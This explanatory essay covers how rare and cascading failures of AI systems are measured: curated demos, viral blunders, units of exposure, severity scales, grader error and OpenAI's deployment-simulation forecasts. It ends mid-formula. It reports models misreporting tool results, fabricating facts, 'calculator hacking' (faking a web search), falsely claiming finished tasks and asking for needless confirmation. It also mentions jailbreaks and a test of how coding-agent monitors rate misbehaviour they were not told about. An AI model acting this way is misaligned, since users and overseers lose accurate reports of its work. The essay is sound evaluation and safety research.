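# Measuring rare failures and cascading errors in AI systems

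## What a demonstration proves and what a failure rate proves

Reliability testing of AI systems means finding out how often a system fails, in what ways, and with what consequences. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. They take a written request (a prompt) and produce a reply piece by piece. The program usually picks each piece partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct reply one time and a wrong one the next. One good answer is therefore only a single sample from the range of possible answers.

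Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that developers may test a model on thousands of examples and then release it to a public that sends billions of queries a day. A fault that occurs once in a million queries will almost certainly escape the developers' tests and then reach the public.

### Basic terms

An *agent* is a model that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. An agent that books flights, for example, searches for flights, compares fares, fills in a form and pays. A *rollout* is one complete run of a model on one prompt or task. If ten customers ask for the same flight, the agent runs ten rollouts, and some may fail while others succeed.

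A *grader*, which can be a person, a program or a model, then labels each rollout as a failure or not. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, uses flight booking to explain what the grader needs to check. An agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome that counts is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads only the closing message would pass an agent that had booked nothing.

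The *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, with both defined before testing. If 3 of 200 booking requests end without a valid ticket, the failure rate is 1.5%. Without definitions fixed beforehand, a tester could later decide that two of the three failures were the airline's fault and report a rate of 0.5% for the same agent.

A *tail failure* is a failure so rare that a test of ordinary size will probably contain few or none. An agent that picks the right day in the wrong year once in 100,000 bookings has a tail failure. A *cascade* is a sequence in which one error raises the probability of further errors, in the same run or in another component. For example, an agent that reads 3 April as 4 March might book the wrong flight, reserve a hotel to match, and pass the dates to a second agent that handles expenses. Mistakes in agents can "propagate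 and compound", in the words of the Anthropic guide, because each action changes the situation the agent faces next.

The two kinds of evidence about such systems that reach the public most often are benchmarks and demonstrations. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026, which an AI system must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. Because the organisers chose the problems beforehand, every problem that a system fails to solve stays in the count. A *demonstration* is a run that someone shows to an audience, such as a video of the booking agent at work. In a *curated demonstration*, the presenter shows one or more runs because they went well and leaves out the unsuccessful attempts.

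### What one success establishes

One success proves that a system can do a task, which is sometimes all anyone needs to know. If a single rollout of the booking agent ends with a valid ticket, the agent can book a ticket, however often it fails later.

Mathematics has the clearest cases. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later that day. The conjecture, due to Leslie Valiant, concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. Their formulas differ only in that the determinant subtracts some of the terms that the permanent adds. A computer can find the determinant of an n × n table with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially in n, and Valiant conjectured that this is impossible for the permanent. Both proofs show that the number of operations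 needed for the permanent outgrows every polynomial. Anthropic's lower bound on that growth is exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3 (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

Both proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, judges that this certifies them well beyond what a journal would normally ask for. Earlier failed attempts do not make a valid proof any less valid, just as wrong guesses at the factors of a large number do not matter once someone has found the right ones and multiplied them together to check.

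One success is enough here because the check comes before anyone relies on the result. Failed attempts only waste computing time. But a booking agent's customer gets one rollout, with no proof checker and no chance to discard a bad run before the airline takes the money.

The proofs also don't show how the same systems would do on the next problem, and estimating that requires a record of their failures. The mathematician Tao (2026) complained in September that nobody could see a clear frontier between the problems that AI can solve and those it cannot. He attributed this partly to the speed of change and partly to AI companies' refusal to disclose their negative results.

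A month later OpenAI supplied a denominator. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large batch of new results from an internal model, together with statistics on how many problems the model had attempted. The number was about 4,000, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems with results, which is 9.3% of those attempted. By their account the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, which brings the rate down to 5.9%. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the 372 at the time, or about 156, and a count of those alone gives 3.9%. (A missing certificate means an unfinished check, not an error.)

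The three percentages describe the same batch of work under three definitions of success. Nobody could have calculated any of them without the figure of 4,000, since 372 results could come from 400 attempts or 400,000. The rate also depends on the problems OpenAI used to measure it. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. A mathematician could learn little from either figure about a problem of a different kind or difficulty.

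### Selection for success

A presenter who can choose among attempts can make a weak system look like a strong one. Suppose a system succeeds in one attempt out of twenty. In a hundred independent attempts, it has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of succeeding at least once. The presenter shows a film of a successful attempt, and the audience cannot tell it from a film of a system that succeeds every time.

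In December 2023, Google released a video that appeared to show its Gemini model responding in real time to speech and live video, for instance by commenting on a drawing of a duck as someone drew it. Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, relays a Bloomberg report that the video's makers had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of its assistant products, defended the video at a conference a few days later. She said that all the prompts and responses were real, and that Google had shortened parts for brevity and disclosed this in the video.

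Google had also published a companion article, *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), which includes some of the prompts and shows how much help the model received. Chen first gave Gemini three photographs of a hand, one at a time, and the model took the fist for a person knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors once it had all three pictures together and a hint that they showed a game. For a trick with a ball under one of three cups, Chen explained the positions, gave two worked examples of a swap, and then asked about a third swap, which the model got right. Chen added that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right" and that swapping two empty cups sometimes seemed to confuse it.

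That remark is the closest the article comes to a failure rate, but it includes no number. Even if Hsiao's defence is entirely accurate, real responses to real prompts show only what the model did on those occasions, and a viewer cannot work out from them how often it would lose track of the ball. The staging was a separate problem, because the task viewers thought they saw (live video and speech) was harder than the one the model had performed. The US advertising industry's self-regulatory body later opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately depicted Gemini's performance and speed. Google then agreed to unlist the video, as BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) records, though it stayed viewable alongside the article on how Google made it. The body did not rule on the merits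 of the claims.

### Selection for failure

Public blunders mislead in the opposite direction. In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, short AI-written summaries, with its search results. Within days people were sharing screenshots of the feature recommending glue to make cheese stick to pizza, or giving a serious answer when asked how many rocks a person should eat. People rarely share screenshots of correct summaries, so a collection of these images contains close to 100% failures whatever the true failure rate is.

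Google's *AI Overviews*, the company's account of the episode, shows how much such a collection can differ from ordinary use. Many of the screenshots were fake. Almost no one had asked about eating rocks before the images spread, and one of the few web pages on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished. Some of the new searches looked to Google like attempts to produce errors. Before launch, the company had tested the feature on samples of typical queries and a share of live search traffic, and had used red-teaming, in which testers look for inputs that make a system misbehave.

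Google responded to the screenshots by reporting fewer than one content policy violation per 7 million unique queries on which an overview appeared. This rate is much better evidence about frequency than the screenshots, but it counts only overviews that broke Google's content rules, for example by being harmful or obscene. An overview can be false without breaking these rules. The denominator counts each distinct query once, even if a million people ask it. On general accuracy, Google said only that AI Overviews did about as well as featured snippets, an older search feature, and it gave no figure for either.

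Red-team results have the same bias as viral screenshots, by design. A team that spends a month looking for a prompt that produces dangerous instructions, and finds one, has shown that the failure exists but not how often ordinary users will encounter it. A search that finds nothing doesn't show that the rate is zero, either. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) that fails in thousands of test attempts and then works within the first million attempts after release.

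### The arithmetic of scale

If a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses on average, developers who test the system on 1,000 prompts have about a 99% chance (0.99999^1,000) of not seeing it. If the public then uses the system a billion times a day, the expected number of failures is 10,000 a day (1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000).

| True failure rate | Chance that a 1,000-prompt test shows no failure | Expected failures per day at a billion uses |
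|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 10,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1,000 |

A test of 1,000 prompts has a better than one-in-three chance of missing even a failure that will happen a million times a day. When the test does catch a rare failure, it can't measure the rate accurately, because the lowest rate above zero it can record is one in 1,000. If a one-in-100,000 failure turns up once, the measured rate will be a hundred times too high. Larger samples help, but the number of prompts needed rises quickly as the failure becomes rarer.

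The calculation assumes that testers draw their prompts at random from the same mix of requests that users will send. If they do, failures that cluster on a few odd questions don't invalidate the calculation. The assumption is false when testers write the prompts themselves, or when the mix changes after the test, as it did once thousands of people had a reason to ask Google about eating rocks.

### Three separate questions

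Three questions about an AI system each need a different kind of test, but people often confuse them: whether it can do a task at all, how often it fails, and how bad its worst failures are.

To find out whether a system can do a task, a tester should give it good conditions and many attempts, then verify the best result. Selecting the best result is legitimate here because one verified success shows that the system can do the task. Repeated failures are harder to interpret. According to the Anthropic guide, when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the cause is usually a broken task or grader rather than an incapable agent.

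To measure how often a system fails, the tester instead picks tasks that resemble real use, fixes them beforehand, and counts every rollout. The same set of tasks can serve both purposes at different times. Engineers at Anthropic start with tasks that an agent mostly fails, to see what it can do. Once it passes nearly all of them, they keep running the set to catch any decline.

An average failure rate doesn't show how severe the worst failures are. Two systems may each fail once in a hundred uses, one by suggesting a poor variable name and the other by mishandling the controls of an industrial plant. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper*, an essay on the reliability of AI agents, that the industry has relied too heavily on average success. They borrow a fuller list of things to measure from aviation, nuclear power and car-making: whether a system behaves consistently, whether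 it copes with imperfect conditions, whether its failures are predictable, and how frequent and severe those failures are. They note that aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a target that specifies severity as well as rate.

Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that a high enough success rate would make the other measurements unnecessary. For agents that work unsupervised in high-stakes settings, they put the necessary rate somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. The upper figure corresponds to the table's failure rate of one in 100,000, or 10,000 failures a day at a billion daily uses. Whether a society can tolerate that many failures depends on what they are. To find out, testers have to search deliberately for severe failures or estimate their frequency from milder cases they can observe.

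## Deciding what counts as a failure and how to detect it

Before running a test, the tester has to decide which outcomes count as failures, how a grader will recognise them, and what counts as one opportunity to fail. This opportunity, called the *unit of exposure*, can be a message, a conversation, a task, an hour of operation or a user.

### Units of exposure

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users in a week. They hold 5,000 conversations with it and receive 50,000 replies. A grader finds 20 harmful replies, spread over 8 conversations with 5 users.

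| Unit | Failures | Opportunities | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 20 | 50,000 | 0.04% |
| Conversation | 8 | 5,000 | 0.16% |
| User | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |

All three rates are correct, although the last is more than twelve times the first. If the 20 replies had gone to 20 different users, the rate per user would be 2% and the rate per reply would still be 0.04%.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures count signs of distress in users rather than mistakes by the model, but the choice between counting users and counting messages affects both kinds of rate in the same way. The gap can be much wider in a selected group. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026)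 studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. All 19 showed delusional thinking, which appeared in 15.5% of their messages. Neither figure applies to the general public, because the researchers chose people who had reported harm.

For an agent that works continuously, failures per hour may be a more useful measure than failures per task. An agent that takes ten minutes per task and fails once in 1,000 tasks fails about once every 167 hours. If a faster version takes one minute per task and fails just as often per task, it fails about once every 17 hours.

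On a platform where many people see the same item, the tester can also count views. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest that measures the share of views that went to content breaking a rule. An item that a million people saw counts a million times, and an item that nobody saw doesn't count at all. (Google's figure for AI Overviews, which counted each distinct query once, did the reverse.)

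The grader also needs enough of the conversation to recognise the failure. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reviews an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one test, a customer with dairy items in the cart mentions a newly discovered dairy allergy but asks to confirm the order anyway. A grader that doesn't compare the agent's last reply with the cart may miss the failure. For simplicity, some designs label only part of the conversation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), for example, labels only the final reply.

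Total harm can rise while the rate falls, whatever unit the rate is measured in. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that exposure to one chatbot hazard roughly tripled while harm per exposure fell by almost half, so total harm grew.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that always fails on certain tasks can have the same average failure rate as one that fails at random. Suppose one booking agent fails for every passenger born on 29 February, about 1 in 1,461, and for nobody else. Another fails at random in about 1 in 1,461 bookings, whoever the passenger is. Both have a failure rate of about 0.07%.

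The *elicitation probability* is the probability that a sampled response to one fixed prompt shows a given unwanted behaviour. The overall failure rate is the average of this probability across all prompts, weighted by how often users send each one. The elicitation probability is 1 for a few prompts and 0 for the rest in the agent with the birthday fault, and 1/1,461 for every prompt in the agent that fails at random.

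If a tester picks 100 passengers and repeats each booking 100 times, the agent that fails at random will produce about 7 failures in the 10,000 rollouts. The agent with the birthday fault has a 93% chance of producing none, because probably none of the 100 passengers was born on that day. If the tester instead books once for each of 10,000 different passengers, either agent will produce about 7 failures. Testers therefore need varied inputs to find failures that unusual inputs nearly always cause, though repeating the same inputs is enough to find failures that happen occasionally on ordinary ones.

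The remedies differ too. Retrying nearly always works for a booking that failed at random, but never for the passenger whose birthday triggers the fault. Most real faults lie somewhere between these extremes.

### Grading severity

To record how bad each failure is, the tester needs a severity scale and a rule for disagreements between graders.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built such a scale for medical advice, using cases based on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Three physicians rated each possible action from 1 to 9, where 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm and 1 meant that taking it could. The potential harm was milder toward the middle of the scale, with none for scores from 4 to 6. An action counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed, and otherwise dropped one tier. The AI systems' advice could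 have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) settled disagreements by taking the more severe label, the opposite of the unanimity rule. This would give a higher count of severe failures from the same ratings, so a tester who chooses the rule after seeing the ratings can change the result.

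Once failures have severity labels, a tester can calculate a *harm-weighted rate* by giving each level a weight and averaging over all runs. Rabanser and colleagues use weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of runs, always at low severity, has a harm-weighted rate of 1% (0.04 × 0.25), the same as an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of runs (0.01 × 1). Four badly sorted lists therefore count the same as one deleted database, though few companies would regard them as equal. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would obscure rare catastrophes.

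*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scored the answers of 21 models to 10,000 questions on a severity scale from 0 to 4, and found that equally accurate models differed substantially in the severity of their errors.

Another approach is to measure *conditional value at risk*, the average loss in the worst runs, such as the worst 5%. Suppose two booking agents each complete 100 bookings. The "frequent" agent overcharges by £20 on ten of them, and the "rare" agent overcharges by £200 on one.

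| Measure | Frequent agent | Rare agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 10% | 1% |
| Average loss per booking | £2 | £2 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% | £20 | £40 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% | £20 | £200 |

The agent that fails rarely has one-tenth the failure rate of the other agent, but its average loss across its worst 1% of bookings is ten times as high. Those five bookings consist of one that lost £200 and four that lost nothing, for an average loss of £40.

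The share has to be small enough for the failure being measured. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that when failures are rarer than the chosen share, the measure is exactly proportional to the ordinary average. The rare agent's £40, for example, is its £2 average divided by 0.05. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, the worst 5% adds no information beyond the average, and the worst 0.01% of a 1,000-run test is less than one run.

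Measuring the worst cases as well as the average may bring only a modest gain in practice. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, scored 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and argue that averages conceal large differences in the worst 5%. But their average and worst-5% scores rank the models in the same order, except for one neighbouring pair. Gemini 1.5 Pro had slightly higher average harm than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.46 against 0.45) but less in the worst 5% (3.50 against 3.78).

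### Refusals, timeouts and harness errors

Some runs end without a gradable result. The agent may refuse or run out of time, or the *harness* may break. The harness is the software that gives the agent its tasks and tools and records what happens.

Whether these runs count as failures depends on the purpose of the rate. A customer whose booking times out has no ticket, so a rate meant to predict customers' experience should include timeouts. A developer comparing two models may want to exclude a server crash that would have stopped either one. Recording each outcome under its own label allows both calculations. In one set of 381 test conversations with the ordering agent, the automatic check reported 121 failures. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent had given no response in all 121, so none of them was a faulty order.

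Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on the task. Refusing to explain how to make a weapon is a success, but refusing to help a patient can be harmful. Wu and colleagues calculated that recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher rate than for any AI system they tested. When testers report a rate of false statements, they must also say whether the total includes questions the system refused to answer.

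Faults in a test can look like failures of the agent. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, found a test that marked "light blue" wrong because the expected colour of a line on a graph was "blue". Rabanser and colleagues discarded 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Measured accuracy then rose for all agents.

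The grader can also fail to return a label. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a model grader checked whether 6,920 answers matched a known unsafe answer. It returned an empty label 5% of the time, and the analysis counted these as "false", which could lower the measured rate of unsafe answers by up to five percentage points. Missing labels distort results more when they are concentrated among the failures. *UDHRBench* (2026) reports that one model grader's safety filter made it refuse to grade some cases, most of which contained violations. Even a tiny share of missing labels can matter when measuring rare events. Moore and colleagues' grader produced badly formatted output for 120 of 391,562 messages, which is more than the 69 messages in which they confirmed that a user expressed suicidal thoughts.

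### Grader error

Two numbers describe how well a grader detects failures. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of good outputs it wrongly flags.

Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 outputs. Its grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent. In a million outputs, the results are roughly these:

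| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flags are real. The raw rate is 0.109%, about 11 times the true rate of 0.01%. There are so many good outputs that wrongly flagging even a very small share of them produces more false flags than there are failures. Dobi and colleagues make the same calculation for a violation ten times as common, where the same false-positive rate makes about half of the flags false.

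A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. Write θ for the true failure rate, *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false-positive rate and *p* for the share of outputs that the grader flags. Real failures contribute *s*θ to the flagged share, and good outputs contribute *f*(1 − θ):

*p* = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)θ

Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by (*s* − *f*) gives the true rate:

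θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, this is (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 1 in 10,000. The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model graders, together with a confidence interval.

The correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so it works only if the tester knows the false-positive rate very precisely. If the tester believes that rate is 0.09% when it is really 0.1%, the corrected failure rate is 2.1 in 10,000, about twice the true rate. If the tester believes the false-positive rate is 0.11%, the result is below zero. A mistake about sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% changes the result only to 1.1 in 10,000.

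People would have to check about 384,000 good outputs to estimate a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value with 95% confidence. Even then, the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from below zero to twice the true rate.

The correction works much better for common events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 94 as similar. This is accurate enough to measure how often reviewers overlap. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 outputs, the same false-positive rate would produce about 320 false flags for every real failure. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, and in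 the worked example that rate is 92% of the measured rate.

A grader's error rates on one model's answers may not hold for another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had models grade two other models' answers to biology questions. One grader separated right from wrong answers fairly well for one model, with a sensitivity 38 percentage points above its false-positive rate, but barely did so for the other, where the gap was 9 points. Correcting both models' scores with the error rates from one could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion that the better model is worse.

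### How accurate model graders are

Recent studies differ widely on how accurate graders are, and graders err in both directions. Mohl and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read records of agents' work and look for four kinds of flaw in the tests. Depending on the model and the flaw, sensitivity ranged from 17% to 93% and the false-positive rate from 3% to 16%. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, caught 175 of 177 unsafe answers but also flagged 112 of 678 safe ones. Three of the graders in *UDHRBench* instead missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, one of them by up to twenty to one.

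The software around a grader can matter as much as the model. In one batch of tests, the ordering agent's automatic check caught none of the 23 defects that human reviewers confirmed. In a later set of 220 conversations, Zhang and colleagues found that the model grader had noted suspected bugs in 125. Its form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed nearly all the problems with carts and confirmations under brand voice. The check that decided whether a conversation passed did not use these scores. With no flags, the correction formula had nothing to correct. The evidence comes from one company's product, but the fault would be easy to reproduce elsewhere.

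Many studies report only how often the grader agrees with people. This can make a grader look better than it is when most cases have the same label, so researchers often add *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model that rated harm in counselling conversations agreed with experts 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Wu and colleagues' grader did much better, with a kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.78 between physicians. Neither result shows whether the false-positive rate is low enough for rare failures. If the true rate is 0.1%, a check of 100 good outputs has a 90% chance of showing no false positives.

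The human labels contain errors as well. OpenAI found that clinicians judging responses to sensitive conversations agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. For *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 flags that looked like false alarms. None was clearly a false alarm, and in 22 cases the grader had found a real error that the reference labels didn't cover.

### Second graders and human audits

One remedy is to count a failure only when two graders agree, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does with two models and two different prompts. If the graders in the worked example made independent mistakes, this would cut the false flags from 1,000 to about 1 and the correct flags from 90 to 81. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the same borderline output can mislead both. At Pinterest, experts who review false flags usually find that the content is borderline. If the second grader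 repeated half of the first one's false flags, 500 would remain.

Favouring agreement between graders also reduces sensitivity. When Mohl and colleagues combined their two graders this way, the false-positive rate for tasks open to guessing fell from 14% for GPT-5.4 alone to 4%, but sensitivity fell from 93% to 52%.

Having people review every flagged output is often the better option. In the worked example, they would read 1,090 outputs and confirm 90 failures. If their judgements are right, the true rate is at least 90 per million, and the tester no longer needs to know the false-positive rate. Dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 90% gives the full rate of 100 per million.

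Sensitivity is harder to establish because it depends on the failures that the grader missed. Only 10 of them are among nearly a million unflagged outputs, so a random sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing none. The tester can improve the odds by sampling more heavily from outputs that a second, stricter grader rates as suspicious. The tester must then weight each audited output by the number of outputs it represents. If people read 25 outputs from a group of 1,000, each one counts 40 times.

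Mohl and colleagues used this kind of weighting when they audited both flagged and unflagged records. They wanted about 100 confirmed flaws for a usable estimate of sensitivity, and struggled to find that many. They calculated that finding 100 by random search requires reading about 1,000 records when one in ten has a flaw. If one output in 10,000 is a failure, the same search requires reading about a million outputs.

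## Building the test from real use

A test can directly estimate the overall failure rate only if its inputs come in the same proportions as in real use. Most pre-release tests use quite different inputs, which developers write by hand, generate with a model, or collect from real prompts that made an earlier model fail. As with red-teaming, a model's failure rate on these prompts doesn't show how often it fails in ordinary use.

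A developer whose product is already in use can also take test inputs from the requests people have sent to it. *Deployment simulation* means replaying real past conversations with a new model to predict its failure rates before release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used the method on several releases and compared its forecasts with what happened afterwards.

### How a simulation works

Suppose that a company's current public model is Y and that it is about to release model X. The method has five steps.

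1. Researchers choose user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete Y's reply and everything after it. The part they keep is the *prefix*.
2. X writes a new reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to those of the public product.
3. An automated audit searches X's replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers haven't been tracking.
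4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list and freeze the grader's instructions for every kind on it. They then count how many of X's replies the grader flags, and that share is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the results with the forecast.

For example, someone asks Y for a recipe and then asks how to halve it. If the random draw picks the second message, X receives the first question, Y's recipe and the request to halve it, and writes only the last reply. The unit of exposure is therefore one reply, and the rates below are per 100,000 replies.

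Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but their errors affect both the forecast and the later measurement. If a grader misses half of all false claims, both figures will be half the true rate, and they will still match. A close match shows that the researchers predicted what the grader would flag, even if many of its labels are wrong.

### Forecasts and outcomes

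Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with four successive models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), in versions that reason in writing before they answer. The researchers forecast the behaviour of each of the last three models from conversations with its predecessor. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 categories, of which 11 were kinds of forbidden or harmful content, such as hate and help with violent crime, and 9 were other behaviours, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

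The team compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's *challenging prompts*, a collection of real prompts that had caused failures. The other assumed that each failure would be exactly as common in the new model as in the previous one.

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. Challenging prompts exist for only nine of the categories, so the three releases gave 27 changes for comparing them with the simulation. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where they had produced no failures from any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts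 7 out of 10, a much smaller gap. For the 14 changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, little better than chance.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4:

| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
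| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast was most accurate for lying about tools, which means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. The real rate more than tripled between the two models, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. A forecast based on the previous rate would have missed the increase.

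Across all three releases, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of these failures are a hundred times as common as others, so a forecast can get a high correlation just by putting them in roughly the right order. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a more useful figure, a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with this error would be 15 or 6.7. The median error for GPT-5.4 alone is about the same, but simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates gives about the same error too.

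The formal comparison also failed to show that the simulation was better. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real counts, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The simulation scored better than the previous rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time (p = 0.66). The simulation's poor forecast for fabricated facts more than accounts for the difference in average score.

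Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which made the previous rates hard to beat as forecasts. The simulation was closer than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes are what a company most needs to know about before a release, but nobody knows beforehand which rates will change. Selecting the categories that did change guarantees that the previous rate is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each one, so the 8 out of 11 overstates how much the simulation would help someone choose between the forecasts in advance.

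The team publicly registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the revised set. The outcomes can't have influenced those forecasts, but OpenAI didn't have them when it released the model. The first set, which it did have, showed no clear advantage over the previous rates (p = 0.64) or the challenging prompts (p = 0.13).

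After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues corrected two errors in the baseline figures that had both favoured the simulation. In the final analysis, the simulation had an advantage over the challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but they don't treat this as confirmation because the correction came late.

### Calculator hacking

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and nobody had a test for it. When the team later used GPT-5 conversations to simulate GPT-5.1's release, the automated audit found it. The GPT-5 conversations didn't need to contain calculator hacking, because ordinary requests were enough to make GPT-5.1 do it.

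This was the only new kind of misbehaviour the team knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, so the audit has one known success, on a fairly common fault. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. If we assume that such an audit reliably catches anything that occurs at least 10 times, a new fault with a rate above about 3 in 100,000 is unlikely, because even at that rate it would have occurred about 20 times on average.

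A related test gives some reason for caution. OpenAI uses a model to monitor its coding agents and rate each problem's severity from 0 to 4. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that researchers removed the description of one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, to see how it would rate misbehaviour they didn't describe. The monitor still gave 95% of the severity-3 cases a rating of at least 2, but rated fewer than half of them 3, the level at which people mainly review them.

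Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

To find out why, the team split the error into two parts. Write *P* for the real rate after release, *A* for the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, and *B* for the rate when it replays GPT-5.2's conversations, as it did for the forecast. Then:

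*B* / *P* = (*A* / *P*) × (*B* / *A*)

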